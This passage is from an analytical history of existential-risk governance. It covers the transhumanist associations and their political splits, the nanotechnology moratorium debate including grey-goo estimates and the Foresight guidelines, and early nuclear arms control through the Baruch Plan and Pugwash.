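Defenders of stronger governance reply that the advantages Lerner sees in competition and backup apply to best-shot problems, where only one effort needs to succeed. Rival vaccine programmes help for that reason, but every additional stockpile of smallpox is another place from which the virus can escape. National accountability is also less of a safeguard than he suggests if, as Drezner says, voters do not reward prevention. There are also options between the present system and a world state, such as an agency with strong powers over one material or one kind of laboratory and none over anything else. Bostrom had already warned in 2013 that talk of speculative risks could be used to excuse oppressive security bureaucracies, and that a poor imitation of foresight might raise existential risk overall.

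These replies are much more convincing for narrow authorities than for universal surveillance. An agency that controls fissile material can leave ordinary people alone, because hardly anyone has any. If people could make a black ball in their kitchens, the agency would have to watch kitchens, and Caplan's fear would apply in full. The strongest case for intrusive power depends on a technology that nobody has found yet.

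Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as close to random, although engineers build each technology from related ones. He proposes mapping possible technologies to show where the dangerous ones lie, so that governments could steer research away from them early rather than police them once they are invented. This would need less coercion than global policing, but somebody would still have to persuade every capable state to avoid the areas marked as dangerous. The map could also help people who want to develop dangerous technologies find them.

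Barrett objects to a world government because peoples and governments want different things, so it would have to favour some over others, and because few countries show any interest in handing over their sovereignty. He would work on the design of particular agreements instead. Grace points out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against an opponent that had none, and that this required no world authority and little enforcement. Barrett attributes this largely to a taboo, which grew partly out of a shared understanding of what nuclear war would mean.

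## Transhumanist associations and their divisions

Transhumanists were arguing about what should replace the rivalry of nation-states long before Bostrom proposed stronger global governance. In the 1990s they set up international associations, one of which took up existential risk as a cause. The associations stayed small, their members often quarrelled, and research on existential risk soon moved to universities.

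### From a mailing list to a world association

Max More, a British philosopher born Max O'Connor, started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988 with a fellow graduate student. They used "extropy", the opposite of entropy, for their hopes of longer life, greater intelligence and expansion into space. They added an email list in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. According to James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), the list attracted thousands of subscribers, most of whom never met another extropian. Hughes, an American sociologist, also took part in the movement. He later ran a rival association and wanted the movement to shift left.

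Most extropians disliked government. In a poll of their mailing list in early 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. More than 80 per cent of respondents were men, and over half were under 30.

Many European transhumanists shared the extropians' hopes but not their politics. In 1998 (1997 according to Hughes), Nick Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) to include a wider range of views and win academic respectability. By 2002 it had 1,500 basic members and an elected board chaired by Bostrom. About a dozen groups in the Americas, Europe and Asia had affiliated, as had the Extropy Institute, after what Hughes calls a tense start. A press article quoted in *democracy at thetranshumapalooza* (2007) put membership at almost 5,000, with student groups from California to Nairobi. The hostile blogger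 who quoted it replied that transhumanism was still an "utterly marginal" subculture even with those numbers.

The WTA broadened the movement's politics much more than its membership. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp cite a 2007 survey of WTA members that drew 760 replies. Ninety per cent of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

In 2004 Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. It became the main organization for technoprogressives, transhumanists who want new technologies to be publicly regulated and fairly shared. The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

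An association with a board could make some decisions that a loose network could not. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. The participants disagreed about whether to expel it, and the ring's owner closed the ring rather than remove the site. In February 2002 the WTA voted that groups preaching racial supremacy were not transhumanist and could not affiliate. But the vote did not bind anyone outside the association, and the neo-Nazi site's founder had already drawn some of the old ring's members into his own new ring.

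### Extinction in the declarations

In 1998 Bostrom and several dozen collaborators, including More, began drafting the Transhumanist Declaration. Humanity+ adopted a revised version in 2009. Both versions differ from the principles More had written for the extropians.

| Text | On catastrophe | On politics |
|---|---|---|
| Extropian Principles, early 1990s | Nothing; one principle is "dynamic optimism" | "Spontaneous order" through voluntary, decentralised coordination |
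| Transhumanist Declaration, first version | Extinction through advanced technology would be tragic, and so would losing its benefits to needless bans | Public debate, and a social order able to carry out responsible decisions; no party line |
| Transhumanist Declaration, 2009 | Reducing existential risks is an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding | Inclusive policy, individual rights, and responsibilities towards future generations |

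The first version of the Transhumanist Declaration warned against a future in which "intelligent life went extinct because of some disaster or war" involving advanced technology. The accompanying Transhumanist FAQ argued that peace and international cooperation would make the misuse of dangerous technologies less likely. It also expressed the hope of extending the rule of law to relations between countries.

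Max More had moved towards the political centre by then. In 2000 he replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", which included the rule of law, and wrote that extropian ideas were compatible with several kinds of liberal society.

Neither version of the Declaration specifies who should reduce existential risks, or with what powers, so a free-market anarchist and a supporter of world government could both sign it.

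### World state, free market or global regulator

Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), trace transhumanist ideas of world order back to Britain after the First World War. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal were socialists who thought nationalism was obsolete and dangerous, and hoped that scientists would run a world government. Haldane initially welcomed the League of Nations as a sign that people wanted a world government, and speculated that biologists would eventually be able to alter the emotions behind nationalism. Bernal put his hopes in the Soviet Union. He expected enhanced humans to settle in space, and thought they might keep Earth as a zoo, managed so well that the people in it wouldn't notice they were in one.

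The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was the first director-general of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, from 1946 to 1948. He wanted education and the mass media to create a single world culture as a basis for later political unity. But Huxley was an anti-communist liberal who doubted that shared ideas could ever fully offset the conflicts between sovereign states. He also supported eugenics and did not question British colonial rule.

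F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist who renamed himself FM-2030, expected computer networks to make direct democracy possible everywhere and government unnecessary. His politics fitted neither left nor right. Hughes (2006) holds that the extropians tied transhumanism to libertarian politics after its long association with the left.

Max More thought that free markets coordinated people better than governments did, and he distrusted even libertarian parties. Some extropians would have kept a minimal state, but most wanted private companies to take over policing, defence and money. They expected governments to survive on land, so they planned to escape to international waters and, later, to space.

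Bostrom wanted to work through states rather than escape them, and proposed that they subsidise beneficial enhancements, ban harmful ones and coordinate against existential risks. In 2002 he wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral objection to violating a country's sovereignty. He later described a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, which might be a world state or a superintelligent AI that enforced treaties. Some libertarian transhumanists called this "AI vanguardism".

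Bell and Taillandier find Bostrom's politics rather conservative because he would strengthen existing institutions and leave the distribution of power mostly as it is. They chose two famous men from each period, all of whom worked mainly in Britain or the United States, so their history is a poor guide to what ordinary members believed.

### Why a shared goal was not enough

The two camps disagreed about institutions partly because they disagreed about the danger. Hughes reports that extropians usually dismissed talk of catastrophe, saying that the problems would be easy to fix or that the rewards justified the risk. Anyone who believes this would see a global regulator as mostly interference, with little protection in return. Bostrom took catastrophe seriously and doubted that markets would prevent it, because measures that protect humanity's long-term survival are unlikely to earn a profit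 now.

Transhumanists also feared regulators because an authority strong enough to stop a dangerous pathogen might also be strong enough to ban genetic enhancement, a concern most other campaigners against catastrophe do not have. This was a practical worry in 2001, when President George W. Bush appointed Leon Kass, a prominent opponent of such technologies, to chair his bioethics council. Hughes wanted transhumanists to take part in democratic politics and win public support by addressing safety and fairness, while More's followers preferred to keep the state weak.

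Bell and Taillandier offer a deeper explanation, which is that transhumanists of all kinds have tended to believe that changing human nature matters more than designing good institutions. Haldane expected biology to remove the causes of war, Esfandiary expected computers to replace politics, and Bostrom hoped that superintelligence might solve coordination problems. People who expect technology to make politics easier have less reason to settle their political differences first. Many also expected this technology soon. On average, Extropians who answered the 2002 poll expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017.

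The dispute reached the WTA's leadership. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes had told the extropians on their mailing list that the movement needed to distance itself from its "anarcho-capitalist roots". He became the WTA's executive director in 2004. The journalist William Saletan reported two years later that a struggle between the libertarian right and the liberal left had broken out that year. According to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), Hughes resigned in November 2006 to spend more time on the IEET, and the vice-chair, Giulio Prisco, replaced him.

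The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) names directors from both the left and libertarian camps. George Dvorsky and Mike Treder worked with the IEET, while Patri Friedman had co-founded an institute that promotes self-governing settlements at sea, with money from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. A year later, Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder left the board. According to an encyclopaedia entry carried by EPFL, a Swiss university, Hughes has since claimed that the left was forced out and that libertarians came to dominate the movement with Thiel's help.

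In a much milder announcement, the IEET (2010) described the four as "stepping down" after eight years and noted that two other IEET associates would remain, including Ben Goertzel as chair. Dvorsky had won a seat for 2009 and 2010 and gave it up halfway through, so he does not seem to have lost a vote. But people also resign from boards they can no longer influence, and Hughes may have been describing that kind of pressure.

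Some people on the other side felt they had lost too. In Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway*, a writer who preferred "suitably outrageous extremes" complained that the association had become a middle-of-the-road body preoccupied with policy and control. By then the extropians had largely folded into Humanity+, and their influence lasted. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* credits the extropians' principles of 1990 as the first fully developed transhumanist philosophy. Humanity+'s executive director is now Natasha Vita-More, a leading extropian and More's wife.

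### Existential risk moves to the universities

While the associations argued, Bostrom was building a research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the study of existential risk as a unified field to his 2002 paper and describes three overlapping waves of research since then.

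The first wave of work on existential risk was openly transhumanist. Bostrom classified disasters by their effect on a future in which people had become "posthuman", with abilities far beyond ours. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", only a narrow and undesirable kind of posthuman life emerges, and in a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses everything worth having. The last three categories make little sense without some idea of what posthuman life should be like.

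The second wave came from effective altruism, which had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Its members first focused on global poverty and chose causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each was. Many then concluded that most of the people they could help had not been born yet. This view, which became known as longtermism, brought the field money and staff. New centres included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Bell and Taillandier report that more than $300 million has gone into AI safety since 2015.

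The third wave drew in researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They pay less attention to single causes, such as an asteroid, and more to what makes societies fragile. In 2014, for example, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined the study of existential risk with research on how much environmental damage the planet can absorb. They wanted to estimate the chance of pushing human society past a threshold from which it could not return.

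Because of these changes, the associations lost their best-known thinker and the cause that was attracting serious money. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, argues that the WTA gave up the more dramatic prophecies to gain respectability and join mainstream debate. The Singularitarians, who expect self-improving AI to end human-directed history, then took over that message and outflanked the WTA.

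The field gained influence but lost an international membership. The WTA had chapters and allied groups in dozens of countries, and its members could vote for the board. The main research centres answer to universities and donors, and most are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, as Cremer and Kemp point out. But Boris Johnson cited Toby Ord's work while he was British prime minister, and a few thousand transhumanists spread around the world were unlikely to get that kind of attention.

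### Whose values the field carries

Critics argue that the field's founders brought transhumanist values into it and that these values remain. Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach "techno-utopian" and say it combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism aims for the largest possible sum of well-being and so favours creating many happy people. Strong longtermism holds that, for some choices, the effects on the distant future matter most.

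Cremer and Kemp's best example is technological stagnation. Under Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new technology would both be existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put those two futures in the same category. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

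They accept that an unpopular view may still be true, but they worry that a small group could use such a view to recommend dangerous policies on behalf of everyone else. They would study how catastrophes happen separately from why extinction would be bad, and give the public more say over which risks to take.

Mollie Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders made transhumanism respectable by talking about safety instead of progress. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that a cluster of related movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, inherited the aims of twentieth-century eugenics and now drives the race to build human-level AI.

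The historical links are real, since Haldane and Huxley both supported forms of eugenics and Bostrom helped found both the WTA and the study of existential risk. A hidden plan is harder to show, because Bostrom published his transhumanist views openly and effective altruists worked on malaria before most of them took an interest in AI. Hughes points out that almost all transhumanists today reject state control of reproduction, although Gebru and Torres would reply that eugenics can also work through individual choices.

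Defenders of the field reply that people can oppose human extinction without being transhumanists. Beard and Torres, who are critical of the first two waves, agree that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing or allowing extinction. Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer work, such as Ord's *The Precipice*, avoids them. Cremer and Kemp are less reassured because Ord still defines existential risk by humanity's "potential", which someone has to specify.

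The reply is sound about the goal, but it does not settle how much people should sacrifice for it. If only the eight billion people alive today count, a policy that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If Bostrom's 10^16 possible future lives count equally, the same policy is worth ten billion lives. The first figure would justify a substantial programme to detect asteroids or secure dangerous pathogens, but only a figure like the second could justify putting the prevention of extinction ahead of nearly everything else.

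Governments can therefore cooperate on many of these dangers without agreeing about the distant future. Their values matter more when the dangerous technology could also bring enormous benefits, as advanced AI could.

### Acceleration or a pause

Many transhumanists want AI to advance quickly because they hope it will cure ageing. Max More's *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress* (2023) defends rapid progress. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, holds that companies should develop AI as fast as they can and that markets will distribute the benefits. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, named his company Extropic. Like the older extropians, the movement's supporters trust unplanned order and are suspicious of regulators.

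Bostrom makes a more qualified case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He leaves out future generations and asks what would be best for people alive today. They will all die eventually without some medical breakthrough, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. For example, a person with 40 years left might expect to live for 1,000 years if superintelligence went well and to die at once if it went badly. Launching it now would increase that person's life expectancy unless the chance of disaster was above 96 per cent. Waiting can still be better if it makes the launch safer. On many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

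Leaving out future people here makes it easier to justify gambling with everyone's life. This complicates the usual criticism of longtermism, that counting trillions of future people leads to extreme conclusions. The result also depends on transhumanist hopes, because a person who doesn't expect superintelligence to extend life, or doesn't want to live for centuries, has much less to gain from the gamble.

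David Wood, a British futurist who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, presents transhumanism as a response to global dangers. He has set out four options for advanced AI, ranging from careful development to a general pause.

Most of these positions belong to individuals rather than organisations. In the 2009 Declaration, Humanity+ committed itself to thinking carefully about how to reduce risks and speed up benefits. The United States Transhumanist Party, founded in 2014, lists longer life and reducing existential risks among its three core ideals. A member of either body could support acceleration or a pause without contradicting these commitments.

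## Nanotechnology and the dispute over a moratorium

Transhumanists had been through an earlier argument about a pause, over nanotechnology. The word can mean making materials with structures a few billionths of a metre across, which was already an industry in 2000. It can also mean molecular manufacturing, a still hypothetical process in which tiny machines would build products atom by atom. The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo". In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler later explained that he had wanted people excited by the benefits to think about the risks too, but had not expected swarms of nanobugs to dominate the public's idea of the subject.

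### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves, so one escaped replicator could become billions, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought small groups would be able to use these technologies, because an engineered plague might take little more than knowledge, while a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and closely guarded information. And companies were developing them for profit, mostly outside the military laboratories that governments control.

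Joy considered defences and rejected them. Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw only one realistic course, "relinquishment", which meant giving up the technologies that are too dangerous and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He never listed the research he would stop, but he did not oppose all genetic engineering. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed with care.

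Joy did not expect promises to be enough. He wanted verification like that for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering commercial laboratories and the internet. This was an odd model, since the bioweapons treaty has no inspectors. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response.

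### What the ETC Group wanted to stop

The ETC Group (the Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration), a small organisation that campaigned against genetically modified crops, took up nanotechnology with an 80-page report, *The Big Down* (2003). Many of its reasons were unrelated to grey goo. Companies were already selling very small particles whose health effects nobody had tested properly, and regulators had allowed them because they were tiny versions of familiar compounds. The group also feared that a few firms would gain a monopoly over processes basic to all industry, and that new weapons would follow. It argued that every industrial revolution since the Renaissance had at first made poor people worse off.

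The ETC Group's concerns included self-replicating machines, but it came to worry more about living organisms altered with nanotechnology. In a later paper, it called the escape of such organisms, or "green goo", a real cause for concern.

The scope of the proposed moratorium varied from one text to another. In its announcement of the report, the ETC Group asked for a halt to the commercial production of new nanomaterials and a global process to evaluate them. In the report, it added that molecular manufacturing must not go ahead, even in the laboratory, without broad public understanding and assessment. On its website, the group also called for a ban on self-assembling nanomaterials and on patents. A statement quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation is narrower, covering only research on molecular self-assembly and self-replication. Opponents tended to attack the broadest version. For example,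 *The Smaller the Better*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, described a comprehensive global moratorium on developing nanotechnology.

Supporters of molecular manufacturing had two replies, which are hard to reconcile. The law professor Glenn Reynolds told Semiconductor Digest that halting it was like halting faster-than-light travel, because nobody was doing it. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which the transhumanist Mike Treder had co-founded, warned that a shutdown would drive research underground and create a black market, as Nanotechnology Now reported. If the technology was as far off as Reynolds thought, there was hardly any research to drive underground, and a halt would have sacrificed very little. A black market would become a serious concern only once somebody knew how to build the machines.

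### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in California in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. Jacobstein writes in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* that researchers met in Monterey in February 1999 and outlined rules meant to reduce the technology's risks while supporting its development. The central rule of the June 2000 draft was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. For example, a replicator might depend on an ingredient that only a laboratory could supply.

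The Foresight Institute wanted researchers to adopt such controls themselves before governments imposed badly informed ones, though it left open whether further controls might be needed. It modeled its proposal on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. The comparison makes self-regulation look stronger than it is, because the NIH could withhold grants from a university that broke its rules and the Foresight Institute had no such power. The recombinant DNA rules had also begun with a moratorium, when leading biologists asked their colleagues in 1974 to put off certain experiments until they had agreed on safeguards.

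Later versions of the guidelines let organisations score their own compliance. In the 2004 version, the Foresight Institute also said that molecular manufacturing could work without self-replication. This concession was important because it let the industry's supporters give up the most frightening machines and keep most of the benefits they hoped for.

### How fast grey goo could spread

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher in Texas, tried to quantify the danger soon after Joy's essay appeared. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, reports that Freitas estimated nanorobots would take about a week to eat the Earth's biomass. The paper Hughes cites, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), gives a range of times that depends on what limits the replicators,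 and does not include the one-week figure.

He assumed that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and that a population of them could multiply its mass by e (about 2.7) every 100 seconds. To absorb all the carbon in living things, the mass would have to grow from 1.7 × 10^-18 kg to about 1.2 × 10^15 kg. That takes 76 such steps, or 7,600 seconds. Other limits make the process much slower.

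| What limits the replicators | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Copying speed alone | About 2 hours |
| Spreading on the wind from one release site | About 30 days |
| Spreading on the wind from 10,000 release sites | About 6 hours |
| Keeping the Earth's surface below the boiling point of water | About 12 days for the last doubling |
| Keeping the warming to about 4 °C | About 20 months |

The last two rows depend on waste heat. Freitas expected replicators to give off about 100 megajoules per kilogram built. If they worked too fast, they would boil or burn the organic matter they fed on, and infrared satellites would detect the hot spots long before that. If they worked slowly enough to stay cool, defenders would have months or years to find them. He also thought a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would be so hard to design that it was very unlikely to arise by accident. This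 makes grey goo mainly a problem of deliberate attack, which is not how Drexler had presented it.

The calculation depends on its assumptions. A machine a thousand times more efficient could complete the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the material it consumes, although Freitas knew of no design that would achieve this. In a message to a transhumanist mailing list, quoted in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Lorrey, 2000), Hal Finney objected that the 20-month scenario made no sense, because the replicators would be detected at some point anyway and might do better to replicate faster and give off more heat. Detection also helps only if somebody has defences ready, and the main defence Freitas proposed was a fleet of other nanorobots.

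Although Freitas supported molecular nanotechnology, he called for constant infrared surveillance, a long-term research programme on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware. By artificial life he meant replicators that forage for themselves. The moratorium would still allow computer simulations, and he opposed a broader one. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he and his colleague Ralph Merkle argue that attempts to block molecular nanotechnology as a whole would fail, and would mostly slow down the responsible groups working on defences.

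### Hughes's case for a global regulator

James Hughes, a former leader of the World Transhumanist Association, agreed with Joy and the ETC Group about the danger but not about the remedy. He argued that even if engineered plagues, grey goo and hostile AI were unlikely, people had to take the risk seriously because the possible harm was so great.

He then argues that a ban would not work. The same research could produce weapons or cure diseases, and governments will not give up the cures. A country that obeyed a ban would also be less able to defend itself against one that cheated, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its bioweapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty. Better technology could also protect people from natural dangers, including new diseases, asteroids and ageing. Hughes suggests that renouncing technology might be riskier over several decades than developing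 it.

Self-regulation seemed to him a welcome first step that could buy time. But companies and governments both have strong reasons to hide what they are doing, so he wanted transnational agencies that could verify and enforce common rules. He proposed several measures:

- Inspectors would visit laboratories, which would have to train and vet their staff and account for dangerous materials.
- Automated systems would watch for trouble worldwide, using satellites to look for the heat of replicators and computer-security networks to look for "self-willed" AI.
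- Machines that synthesise DNA would carry electronic locators, refuse to make dangerous pathogens, and go only to approved laboratories.
- National and transnational authorities would review some research before publication.
- States that broke the rules would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force.
- Governments would pay for research on safer designs and countermeasures, partly through a tax on the companies that profit from the technology.

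Hughes acknowledged several obstacles to his proposed regime. Neither Washington nor Moscow would accept "anytime, anywhere" nuclear inspections in the 1990s, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have strengthened checks on biological weapons. Companies fear for their trade secrets. Dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology could be done in a very small building, and AI research doesn't need a dedicated one. UN members have shown no wish to create a force that could impose world law, and industry has too much influence over existing standards. Hughes also expected libertarians to see his regime as little better than a ban. He concluded that only a global movement could make governments and companies accept it.

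Most of these obstacles apply to Hughes's own plan at least as much as to a ban. Joy had pointed out that verification gets harder as forbidden work looks more like permitted work. If all nanotechnology were illegal, an inspector would only have to find a laboratory, whereas under Hughes's rules the inspector would also have to understand what the laboratory was making. His plan is more attractive because it gives up fewer benefits, but he does not show that it would be easier to enforce.

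The positions were closer than the language suggested:

| Who | What should stop | Who should make sure |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Technologies that are too dangerous | Inspectors, and scientists willing to blow the whistle |
| ETC Group | New commercial nanomaterials, and molecular manufacturing until society has assessed it | A new international convention |
| Foresight Institute | Replicators that can survive in the wild | Researchers themselves, at least at first |
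| Freitas | Foraging replicators made of non-biological hardware | An international moratorium, with satellite surveillance |
| Hughes | Dangerous uses and unsafe practices | Transnational agencies with powers of enforcement |

All five opposed releasing self-replicating machines into the environment. The ETC Group's proposed convention for evaluating new technologies would also have performed some of the functions Hughes wanted his agencies to perform. Hughes needed a mass movement, and the ETC Group was one of the few organisations trying to build one, but he called such critics Luddites and described the group's moratorium as covering all nanotechnology research. The ETC Group distrusted the companies and governments that would have had to run any regulator. Transhumanists also hoped that nanotechnology would keep them alive, so they saw even a temporary halt as harmful.

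### Whether complete bans are possible

Hughes concludes from the history of arms control that complete prohibition of such technologies has never been politically feasible. This is true of whole fields, since states have never tried to abolish microbiology or nuclear physics by treaty, but they have completely prohibited particular uses of a technology. Joy's examples were the conventions of 1972 and 1993, which ban biological and chemical weapons but allow vaccines and fertiliser. In 1995 governments also agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and hospitals could still use lasers. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can break such a ban, not that governments are unable to agree on one.

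The temporary pause by biologists in 1974 held, probably because it was short, covered a few kinds of experiment and had a clear end. The non-binding 2010 call for a halt to most geoengineering is weaker evidence that temporary halts can work, although campaigners call it a "de facto moratorium" in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Big Bad Fix*.

A ban on foraging replicators would have been a narrow one of this kind, and Hughes's objections barely apply to it. If the Foresight Institute was right that factories could do without self-replication, the ban would have prevented few peaceful uses. Foraging replicators were not essential for defence either, since Freitas preferred defensive nanorobots that could not copy themselves. A secret laboratory would still have been very difficult to find.

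### Rules for materials, none for replicators

International bodies dealt with nanotechnology that was already on sale. The European Commission (2004) noted that consumers could buy cosmetics, clothing and sporting goods made with it. In 2005 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which issues voluntary technical standards, set up a committee on nanotechnologies. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the committee's four working groups covered terminology, measurement, health and safety, and material specifications.

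The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, set up a working party on manufactured nanomaterials in 2006. Its members divided up the safety testing of substances such as carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide so that they would not have to repeat each other's work. In 2013 the OECD's governing council recommended that governments regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemicals laws, adapted where necessary. The recommendation is not legally binding and falls far short of the moratorium the ETC Group had called for, but it did address the group's complaint that tiny particles were escaping scrutiny.

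Nothing similar happened for self-replicating machines. A laboratory can measure the damage carbon nanotubes do to rats, and a factory inspector can measure the dust workers breathe, but nobody had a replicator to test. Many scientists doubted that there ever would be one, including Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on carbon molecules and argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In the National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator*, a group of American researchers was asked only to propose a plan for a simplified replicator.

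The remoteness of the danger explains this result better than the quarrel does. Campaigners and industry disagreed just as sharply about nanomaterials, but governments still produced standards and shared test results because products were on sale and workers were breathing the dust. Both sides of the quarrel also had access to international bodies. The Foresight Institute took part in the ISO committee's work through its American advisory group, and a UN office published ETC Group's *Downsizing development* (2008). Even if they had brought a joint proposal on replicators, officials would have had no product to regulate and no injured people to answer to. Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely within 20 years, but that period has passed and free-living nanorobots still do not exist.

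The quarrel may still have wasted an opportunity. A ban on something that nobody can make threatens no industry and eliminates no jobs, so Freitas, Hughes and the ETC Group would have been asking very little of governments if they had issued a joint statement against foraging replicators. The statement might have had no effect, but governments would probably find such a ban much harder to agree on after a company or an army had built the first machine.

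## Nuclear weapons, their inspectors and the ban treaty

Governments began negotiating over nuclear weapons only after the first ones had been built. When the UN took up the subject in 1946, the United States had already dropped two atomic bombs on Japan and was making more, and the Soviet Union was trying to build its own.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb fuel. Most of the design came from an American panel whose leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer. The panel doubted that inspection alone would work, because an inspector in a national plant would have to show that somebody was misusing it. If the authority alone were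 allowed to run such plants, any national plant would itself be a violation.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors and inspectors early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working. This might have left Soviet mines and factories exposed with the American bombs still in place. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty under which states would destroy all their bombs within three months, with controls to follow, which might have left Washington with no bombs and no inspectors in Russia. This looks like an assurance problem in which each side wanted the other to take the first risk.

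Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union was usually outnumbered at the UN and regarded the veto as its main protection there. The demand gained Washington little, since punishing a great power would have meant war whatever the voting rules. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

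The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a fairer sequence of steps. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring the ban and the controls into force together, but the two sides still disagreed about who should own the plants. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. If Stalin wanted a bomb even if the Americans had none, the problem was a prisoner's dilemma, which no order of steps would have solved.

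### What the Pugwash scientists achieved

Scientists began their own talks after the official ones stalled. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto that urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project, helped organise the conferences that followed. Participants came as individuals and talked in private. The Soviet members needed official permission to travel, which led some Westerners to dismiss Pugwash as a front, but it also meant they could report to people in power.

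The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case for their influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Talks on ending all nuclear tests had stalled over how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union suspected the visits would be used for spying. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would reduce the need for visits. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the deal fell through.

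In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. Pugwash's best-documented idea had therefore been meant for an agreement that never came about. Evangelista also credits physicists inside the Soviet weapons programme, including Andrei Sakharov, who had urged the government to accept a partial ban. But self-interest explains much of the result. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet leaders, parents worried about fallout in milk, and both governments hoped to hinder China. They also gave up little, since they went on to conduct most of their nuclear tests underground.

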